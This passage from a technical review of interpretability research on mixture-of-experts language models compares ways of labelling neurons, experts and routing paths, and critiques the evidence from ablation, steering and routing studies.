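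Newer work has found single neurons with large effects. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and measured the margin by which each model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron accounted for 53% of this margin. In each of the other three, two neurons together accounted for 54 to 57%.

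Blocking a single expert can also change a model's output in line with the expert's label. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small language model with 1,024 experts per layer, each a single neuron. They labelled each expert by the words its output vector promotes. Blocking one expert labelled as temporal lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7% on suitable prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered that of place words by 23.2%. Blocking an expert for numbers or for connecting words such as "Moreover" had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the router, which rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts, so the result doesn't count against the two labels.

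The random-expert control has the same weakness. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a random expert would seldom have been running. A better comparison would be to block another expert that the router selected on the same prompts. The labels also come from the output vectors, so it is not very surprising that removing one makes the words it promotes less likely.

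Researchers can also measure an expert's direct contribution without deleting the expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* does this with a trigger word and a target word for each label.

### Labels written from a unit's effect

A language model predicts what comes next, so a unit that responds to one thing may promote another. About 8% of the experts in Ternovtsii and Bilak's model respond to one concept and promote a different one. Some, for example, respond to verb stems and promote word endings. Monet's "Electromagnetism" expert might likewise respond to "Maxwell" and promote "equations". If so, a label that describes the name, based on the expert's top examples, and one that describes the next word, based on its effect, could both be right.

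Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared these two kinds of label. To write labels from effects, they used two methods:

- Vocabulary projection multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens. An explainer then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
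- Token change amplifies the unit on 32 random texts and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

The researchers tested every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model generated text, then did the same with two random units. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

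For neurons in a Llama 3.1 model, 86% of labels written from top examples passed the input test, compared with 74% for token change and 71% for vocabulary projection. The order was reversed in the output test. For autoencoder features in Gemma 2, 57% of labels from vocabulary projection passed that test, compared with 55% for token change and 49% for top examples. Combining the methods generally worked best on both tests. The input test is lenient because a label that is far too broad can still pass by producing a slightly higher average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues made a stricter comparison of measures, but deliberately limited it to labels that describe inputs.

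Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 features to see how they related, using descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41%, the labels were similar. In 23%, the effect was a more general version of what activated the feature. In another 23%, the two labels described different parts of one function. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, which makes sense in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

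Some features are much easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. But labels based on effects also have limits. Vocabulary projection works worse in early layers, whose outputs pass through many more steps before they influence the next token, and a list of tokens can't easily describe a feature that tracks position in a text.

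The distinction matters when researchers choose features for controlling a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that features whose effect on generated text matches the tokens they promote work much better than features that are merely active on those tokens, even when the latter look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics doesn't give the best results.

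### The effect depends on strength and context

Amplification can also push a model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of a small Qwen model whose top examples suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". The unmodified model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification of the feature reduced this share to zero, though it should have stayed high if the label were correct. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Whether a test confirmed or refuted the label could therefore have depended on the strength used.

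*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same intervention can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. It proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts. For the "U.S. States" expert, this would mean testing news datelines, postal addresses and ordinary sentences separately.

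### When other units compensate

Deleting a unit can have little effect even if the unit normally does exactly what its label describes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers delete one attention layer, another can increase its contribution and make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across ordinary text and in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied widely.

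Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which no unit has to react to the deletion as such. Some units, which they call counterweights, already oppose the main neuron in the unmodified model. When its signal disappears, their opposition disappears too. They describe a unit's contribution to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main neuron's signal. It is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when the neuron has the value it would have for the opposite answer. The term "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neuron, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

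For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the unmodified model and +0.5 when the main neuron's signal is removed, a gain of 1.5. If that signal directly adds 5 to the right answer's lead, removing it lowers the lead by only 3.5. Judging the neuron by the deletion would therefore underestimate its direct effect by 30%.

Of the 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal, so deleting a neuron can also exaggerate its direct contribution. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. These results are good evidence for the explanation on true-or-false questions, but Ahmad and colleagues had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

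Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of the Qwen model one at a time, its recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact. Suppressing all three together turned much of this text into sentences filled with placeholders. A strict automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the model's activations were shifted by the same amount in random directions.

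Redundancy matters especially for experts. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) deleted the seven highest-weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts in a single layer. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised the average prediction loss by less than 0.083, where a rise of 0.083 makes the correct next token about 8% less probable. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, which makes the correct token about 35% less probable. Deleting one correctly labelled expert in an early layer might therefore change almost nothing.

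The same study tested whether routing statistics predict which expert's deletion does more damage. At 200 token positions per test, Engmann and colleagues deleted the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, such as how often the router uses it, and then the one that ranked lowest. In three mixture-of-experts models, none of the four statistics reliably predicted which deletion caused the larger loss. Even the routing weight on the token itself was a reliable predictor only in OLMoE's last layer. This qualifies the finding in *MoE Lens* that the highest-weighted expert comes close to the whole layer's prediction. An expert's output can resemble the layer's output without the expert being indispensable, because the other experts' outputs may resemble it too.

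In Monet, dozens of experts are active on a token, so a researcher could delete all the experts that are highly active on state names, restore only expert 73,329, and measure how far the probability of the correct state name recovers. Restoring a different expert with similar routing scores on the same tokens would serve as the control. If the probability recovered more with expert 73,329 than with the control, and did so for states but not for Canadian provinces in the same kind of address, the result would support the label "U.S. States" over "place names that complete an address".

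## Can one label describe a whole expert?

Expert 73,329 in Monet has 16 neurons. Most mixture-of-experts models have fewer and much larger experts. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each layer with 1,024 neurons each, and its router selects eight experts for every token. Researchers disagree about whether an expert this large has a single role.

### Domains, tokens, tasks or collections

Some researchers think each expert handles a broad domain, such as biology or programming, while others think routing mostly follows the token itself. Olson and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no consistent link between experts and topics, but found signs of experts for special characters and auxiliary verbs. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. According to Lasy and colleagues, an expert handles a collection of unrelated subjects,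 so any short label leaves most of them out.

If routing depended only on the token, a word would go to the same experts whatever it meant. Olson and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They counted the experts that the two sentences had in common and corrected for chance:

overlap = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

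DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. Corrected for chance, an overlap of five experts would be (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.61. In DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller Mixtral models, the overlap was higher when a word had the same sense in both sentences. Routing therefore depends on more than the token, although sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have more similar topics. The difference was greater in larger models, but Olson and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's training or its larger number of experts might explain this.

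The current token matters more in some models than in others. Lasy and colleagues used it alone to predict which experts the router would select. The average F1 was 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that selects 4 of 32 experts. Predicting that every expert is always active would give 0.22 in both. Predictions from sparse-autoencoder features, which can also reflect context, reached 0.74 in the OLMoE layer and 0.73 in the gpt-oss-20b layer.

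Lasy and colleagues also looked for broad domains in gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts, code and web pages. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by the source's share of all tokens. An expert devoted to one source would have a very high ratio for that source and ratios near zero for the others. Some experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. This is good evidence against domains that match the sources, though Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could still have a domain that includes text from several sources.

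### Single neurons inside experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* begins its case for whole-expert labels by comparing neurons in six mixture-of-experts models with neurons in six dense models. It tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept, it collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. It trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons, chosen by the difference in their mean activation between examples and non-examples, and tested the probes on a held-out quarter of the tokens.

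In the dense models, probes on one neuron often did badly and improved with more neurons, while in the mixture-of-experts models a probe on one neuron was often nearly as good as a probe on 64. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, did better than the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects a sixteenth.

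However, each score comes from the best layer for the concept or, in mixture-of-experts models, from the best expert in any layer, so those models have far more candidates. The tests also differ in size, because an expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sends to that expert.

| Model | Share of experts selected | Candidates for each concept | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
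| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 experts | 312 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 experts | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 experts | 78 |

In any search over many units, having more candidates raises the best score expected by chance. Suppose every probe in OLMo-7B and OLMoE had a true F1 of 0.80. If the errors were independent, the best of 32 probes on 1,250 tokens would score about 0.83 by chance, and the best of 1,024 probes on 156 tokens about 0.91. The paper mentions no separate set of tokens for choosing the expert.

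Filtering the tokens may matter even more. If the router sends an expert 600 tokens that fit the concept and 30 that don't, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.98. The router has already separated the concept from other text, so the neuron needn't contribute anything. The paper acknowledges that the router acts as a first filter but doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens afterwards.

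Both effects tend to be stronger in models with more experts and sparser routing, which also have the best scores. The advantage over dense models may be real, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, balance the examples, and report scores for typical experts as well as the best.

Even if each neuron in an expert has one clear role, those roles could be unrelated. The study argues that the router prevents this by sending each expert related tokens.

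### Labels from the strongest contributions

To label whole experts, the study took one random 32-token excerpt from each document until it had two million tokens, or about 62,500 excerpts. For each expert, it ranked the excerpts by the expert's largest contribution to the layer's output at any token. It then divided the top 40 at random. The explainer received 20, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. Another ten served as active examples for the scorer, and the last ten as inactive examples for other experts.

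The study labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 exceeded 0.9. The label for one OLMoE expert describes the endings of chemical and biological terms, such as "amine" in "glutamine". An ERNIE expert responds to words such as "and" and "or" and promotes likely continuations. A Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

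The top 40 excerpts are only 0.06% of the sample, and both the labels and the tests depend on them. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer has a label about closing LaTeX brackets, with a perfect F1 of 1.0. The study also divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups of similar tokens and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the tokens each expert receives with the average for its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For this expert it was only 0.065, and according to the paper, the expert receives all kinds of tokens. For the tokens its output promotes, the divergence was 0.349. The label describes the expert's strongest contributions well, but not the text that the router sends to it.

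The study repeated this comparison with 10 to 5,000 groups. In late layers, the values for promoted tokens rose sharply as the groups became finer, and the study presents this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Some rise can be expected for any expert, because merging groups can hide a difference between two distributions but can't create one. The shape of the rise is therefore more informative than the rise itself.

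In a further test, a language model used each label to write new prompts. Each prompt contained a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The study tested ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers on 20 prompts each. It ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. The labelled expert ranked in the top eight in most cases. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the labelled expert on prompts written for other experts.

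Ranking first is good evidence that the label describes a real effect, because the prompts were new and the experts were chosen at random. Ranking among the first eight is weaker evidence, because only eight experts run on a token, and any of them that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. Random routing would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time, so the 80% is meaningful only by contrast with the prompts written for the expert, on which the router consistently selected it. Those prompts can't reveal the expert's other roles, because they were written to fit the label.

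### Eleven clusters instead of one

Lasy and colleagues start by comparing the number of subjects with the number of experts. The autoencoders they used for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, or 4,096 for each of a layer's 32 experts, so many fine-grained subjects must share an expert. The question is whether those subjects are related.

They give two reasons to expect one expert to handle unrelated subjects. First, subjects that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, as in superposition. Second, training usually penalises uneven use of the experts. If each batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many subjects.

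To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues looked for the features that lead the router to select each expert. An expert's margin is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. They estimated each feature's effect on the margin as

effect = z × (d · ∇m)

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction and ∇m is the gradient of the margin, which indicates how the margin changes as the token's vector changes. They averaged the positive effects over tokens that went to the expert and subtracted the average over tokens that didn't.

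A language model described the 20 features with the highest values for each expert, and the descriptions were grouped by similarity into about 50 clusters. According to the paper, an expert with a single domain would have all 20 features in one cluster. Twenty random features would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters on average if the clusters were equally large. The experts' features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

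Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, to isolate what distinguishes the experts from each other, and this rule may have raised these numbers. For example, two medical experts might have the same 20 most important features, all in one cluster. If one expert gets 12 of them and the other gets 8, they have to fill their remaining 8 and 12 places with less important features. They could then occupy up to 9 and 13 clusters, although each would occupy only one without the rule. The rule could also lower the count by removing widely shared features, such as those for punctuation, from an expert that otherwise has one subject. Lasy and colleagues don't report the count without the rule, so the size and direction of its effect are unknown.

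The reference values of 1 and 16.6 are also rough. Lasy and colleagues give medicine as an example of a broad domain that contains anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. These could fall into three different clusters, so even a purely medical expert might not score 1. Random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters if the clusters differed in size. For example, if ten equally large clusters held 60% of the features and 40 small ones shared the rest equally, the expected number would be 14.4.

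The cluster counts are good evidence that experts don't each specialize in one narrow subject, but they can't rule out that each performs one narrow task. An expert that performs the same operation in physics papers, legal texts and computer code would have features in several clusters, because the descriptions cover what activates the features, not what the expert does. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such functional similarity may be a productive way to understand routing, but leave testing this to future work.

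### Labels with several parts

If an expert has several unrelated roles, its label can list them. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues selected 45 features and, for each feature, collected excerpts where the router selected the expert and excerpts where the feature was active but the router didn't select the expert. The explainer received the excerpts grouped by feature and combined them into one description. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

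Lasy and colleagues tested these labels on 15 active and 85 inactive excerpts per expert, and compared them with labels from other methods:

| Basis of the label | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Strongest contributions, as in *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A list of the 100 tokens that most often accompany the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |

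A scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.26, so the grouped labels are clearly informative but far from complete. In a check on 150 examples, the scoring model agreed with people 86% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (81%).

Length explains part of the difference, because 12 words can hardly cover four unrelated subjects, but not all of it. Lasy and colleagues also gave the explainer ordinary excerpts ranked by routing weight, with nearly the same instructions and no 12-word limit. The resulting labels scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b and were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.30. In one version of the grouped method, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64. Adding more features brings diminishing returns, as going from 25 to 45 lengthened the descriptions by about 90 tokens and raised the score by only about 0.03.

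### Why the scores disagree

Labels based on the strongest contributions mostly scored above 0.8 in *The Expert Strikes Back*, yet averaged 0.31 on OLMoE in Lasy and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | *The Expert Strikes Back* | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active and inactive examples | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| Source of the active examples | The expert's 40 strongest excerpts | Any excerpts with a token that goes to the expert |
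| Source of the inactive examples | The strongest excerpts of other experts | Random excerpts in which no token goes to the expert |
| What counts as a match | A rough fit between the label and the marked tokens | A specific match in context |

The mix of active and inactive examples alone has a large effect on F1. A label that fits 80% of active examples and 20% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.80 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. This drop is about half the gap between 0.80 and 0.31. Given their precision and recall, the grouped labels on gpt-oss-20b would have an F1 of about 0.72 in a balanced test.

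The choice of active examples probably explains much of the remaining difference. A label written from an expert's strongest excerpts is likely to fit other excerpts from the same top 40, but an ordinary excerpt may reflect a different role. Lasy and colleagues found that 19% of the labels based on the strongest contributions in OLMoE were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. The inactive examples in *The Expert Strikes Back* may also have been easy to reject, because excerpts that strongly involve another expert are likely to have a distinctive subject. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer and different language models, so the tests can't separate all these causes.

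A label with an F1 above 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in the other can be a good description of when the expert contributes most and a poor description of when the router selects it. The results of *The Expert Strikes Back* favour labelling the whole expert to describe when it contributes most. For describing when the router selects it, Lasy and colleagues' results favour labelling the features that influence the router and listing them.

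### Domain neurons spread across experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, published in November 2026, looks for specialisation in neurons and ignores the divisions between experts. It ranks neurons by a score called Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP):

importance = √( Σₜ [g(t) a(t)]² ) × ‖v‖

Here a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, g(t) is its expert's routing weight and ‖v‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. If g(t)a(t) is 0.6 on one token, 0.8 on another and zero elsewhere, and ‖v‖ is 2, the importance is √(0.36 + 0.64) × 2 = 2. A neuron can therefore rank highly by making a few large contributions or many small ones.

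The study applied RAMP to six models, using texts from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. It split each domain's documents in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of a domain shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Different domains shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% for random selections.

Some of this overlap could arise because a domain's texts go to the same experts each time. To check, the study selected the same number of neurons in each expert at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than this random baseline, so the neurons that mattered within each expert were also similar across the two halves.

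However, the domains weren't spread evenly over the experts. For each domain, the study took the neurons selected for that domain alone and looked for experts with an unusually large share of them. On average, 13 to 23% of a layer's experts had such a share for a given domain, and together they contained 66 to 83% of these neurons. The router also favoured these experts on new text from the domain. Across experts, the median rank correlation between the concentration of a domain's neurons and the router's preference for the domain was 0.37 to 0.67. Part of this correlation is built in, because RAMP includes the routing weight. Dividing each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received lowered the correlations to 0.16–0.38, but they remained positive in every model.

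An expert can thus be active unusually often on medical text and contain many medical neurons, yet also be used for other domains. This would explain why some studies find domain experts and others don't. The result favours labelling neurons rather than whole experts, although RAMP identifies only which neurons matter for a domain, not what each one responds to.

Even "domain" may be too simple a description of these neurons. For the same content, neurons selected using multiple-choice questions and those selected using ordinary text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61 to 67% within the same format. Some neurons that look medical when selected using multiple-choice questions may therefore respond to the question format. This matters for Monet because Park and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to assign its experts to domains.

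A neuron's importance can also change during training. In OLMoE, the rank correlation of neuron importance between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.34. Expert rankings were more stable than neuron rankings between neighbouring checkpoints, with median correlations of 0.99 and 0.94. Both rankings hardly changed after the model's first round of fine-tuning on example answers. A neuron label from an early checkpoint therefore needs retesting before anyone applies it to the finished model.

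### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose a unit larger than an expert, called a path. A token's path is the sequence of its highest-scoring experts, one from each of several consecutive layers. They followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens with identical paths. One group contains words for "overseas" in English and Chinese. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat.

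In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also traced 500 colons through all 48 layers. The colons took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and explanations, and in times such as 09:30. The same token can therefore take different paths depending on its function, though the surrounding text also differed a great deal.

Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, different paths. If the layers routed independently and at random, ten million tokens would contain only one or two pairs of tokens with the same path. The groups therefore reflect real regularities. But any fine enough division of a model's vectors will put similar tokens together, so coherent groups don't by themselves show that paths have a special role.

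Ye and colleagues address this by splitting each token's vector into two perpendicular parts, only one of which can affect the router's scores. The router calculates these scores by multiplying the token's vector by one weight vector per expert, so anything perpendicular to all the weight vectors doesn't change the scores. In gpt-oss-20b, each layer has 32 experts, so the part that affects the scores has at most 32 of the vector's 2,880 dimensions.

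They then clustered the tokens separately by each part, using 32 clusters per layer, and grouped tokens that shared clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. At least 95% of the sampled groups from each part were interpretable according to an automated rating. Ten tokens from a group based on the readable part included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the unreadable part. The unreadable part mainly grouped repetitions of the same token, while the readable part grouped different words with a similar function.

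This is good evidence that the router responds to more than token identity in these layers. It is weaker evidence that we should label paths rather than single experts, because Ye and colleagues didn't compare how well the two kinds of label score on new text. A path is also a much narrower unit than an expert, and one concept may be spread over many paths. A path label could then have high precision for the concept but miss most of the text about it.

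### Models designed for clearer units

Monet reduces the number of subjects per expert by having 262,144 experts in each layer, twice as many as the gpt-oss-20b autoencoders have features. Lasy and colleagues regard this as a way around the shortage of experts in ordinary models. The design therefore makes experts easier to label, but Monet's tidy lists don't establish that the labels are right, since several of the lists fit other labels just as well.

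Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X so that its neurons could be labeled. The model has only eight experts per layer and selects two. It combines a sparsity-based router with ReLU neurons, and Yang and colleagues evaluate neuron activations multiplied by routing weights.

They compared it with other designs on chess games, using two scores. Coverage is the F1 of the best unit for each property of the board, averaged over properties. Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board state. All the models had similar prediction losses, between 0.210 and 0.213.

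| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model similar to GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, horizontal version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical version | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts design | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from using a mixture of experts at all, since the Switch Transformer scored nearly as well as MoE-X. Coverage is based on the best unit for each property, so the larger number of neurons in these models may also have helped. The improvement in reconstruction came mainly from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 when added to the standard design. The new router then raised the score to 0.840.

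Monet did worse than the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't function independently because their routing scores depend on shared halves. However, they describe the test in terms of neuron activations, while Park and colleagues label Monet's experts. A test of neuron activations ignores the output vectors, which are the only difference between experts that share neurons in the horizontal version. The result is evidence against labelling Monet's neurons, at least in chess, but it is little evidence for or against labelling its experts.

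Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text and tested labels for 1,000 random neurons. For each neuron, the scorer had to tell 100 active excerpts from 100 inactive ones. Ten of the active excerpts came from each tenth of the neuron's activations. The small MoE-X scored as well as a sparse autoencoder on the small GPT-2 model, and the medium MoE-X scored higher. The second comparison is uneven because the medium MoE-X uses 555 million parameters per token, while the small GPT-2 has 124 million in total.

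A clearer advantage of MoE-X is that it doesn't need an imperfect reconstruction of its activations. On one collection of web text, the small GPT-2 had a perplexity of 22.8, which rose to 31.6 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, though it uses more parameters per token than GPT-2. The Switch Transformer of the same size reached 18.4, so the small MoE-X's clearer neurons came with somewhat worse prediction. At medium size, MoE-X had a lower perplexity than the Switch Transformer, 14.8 compared with 15.4.
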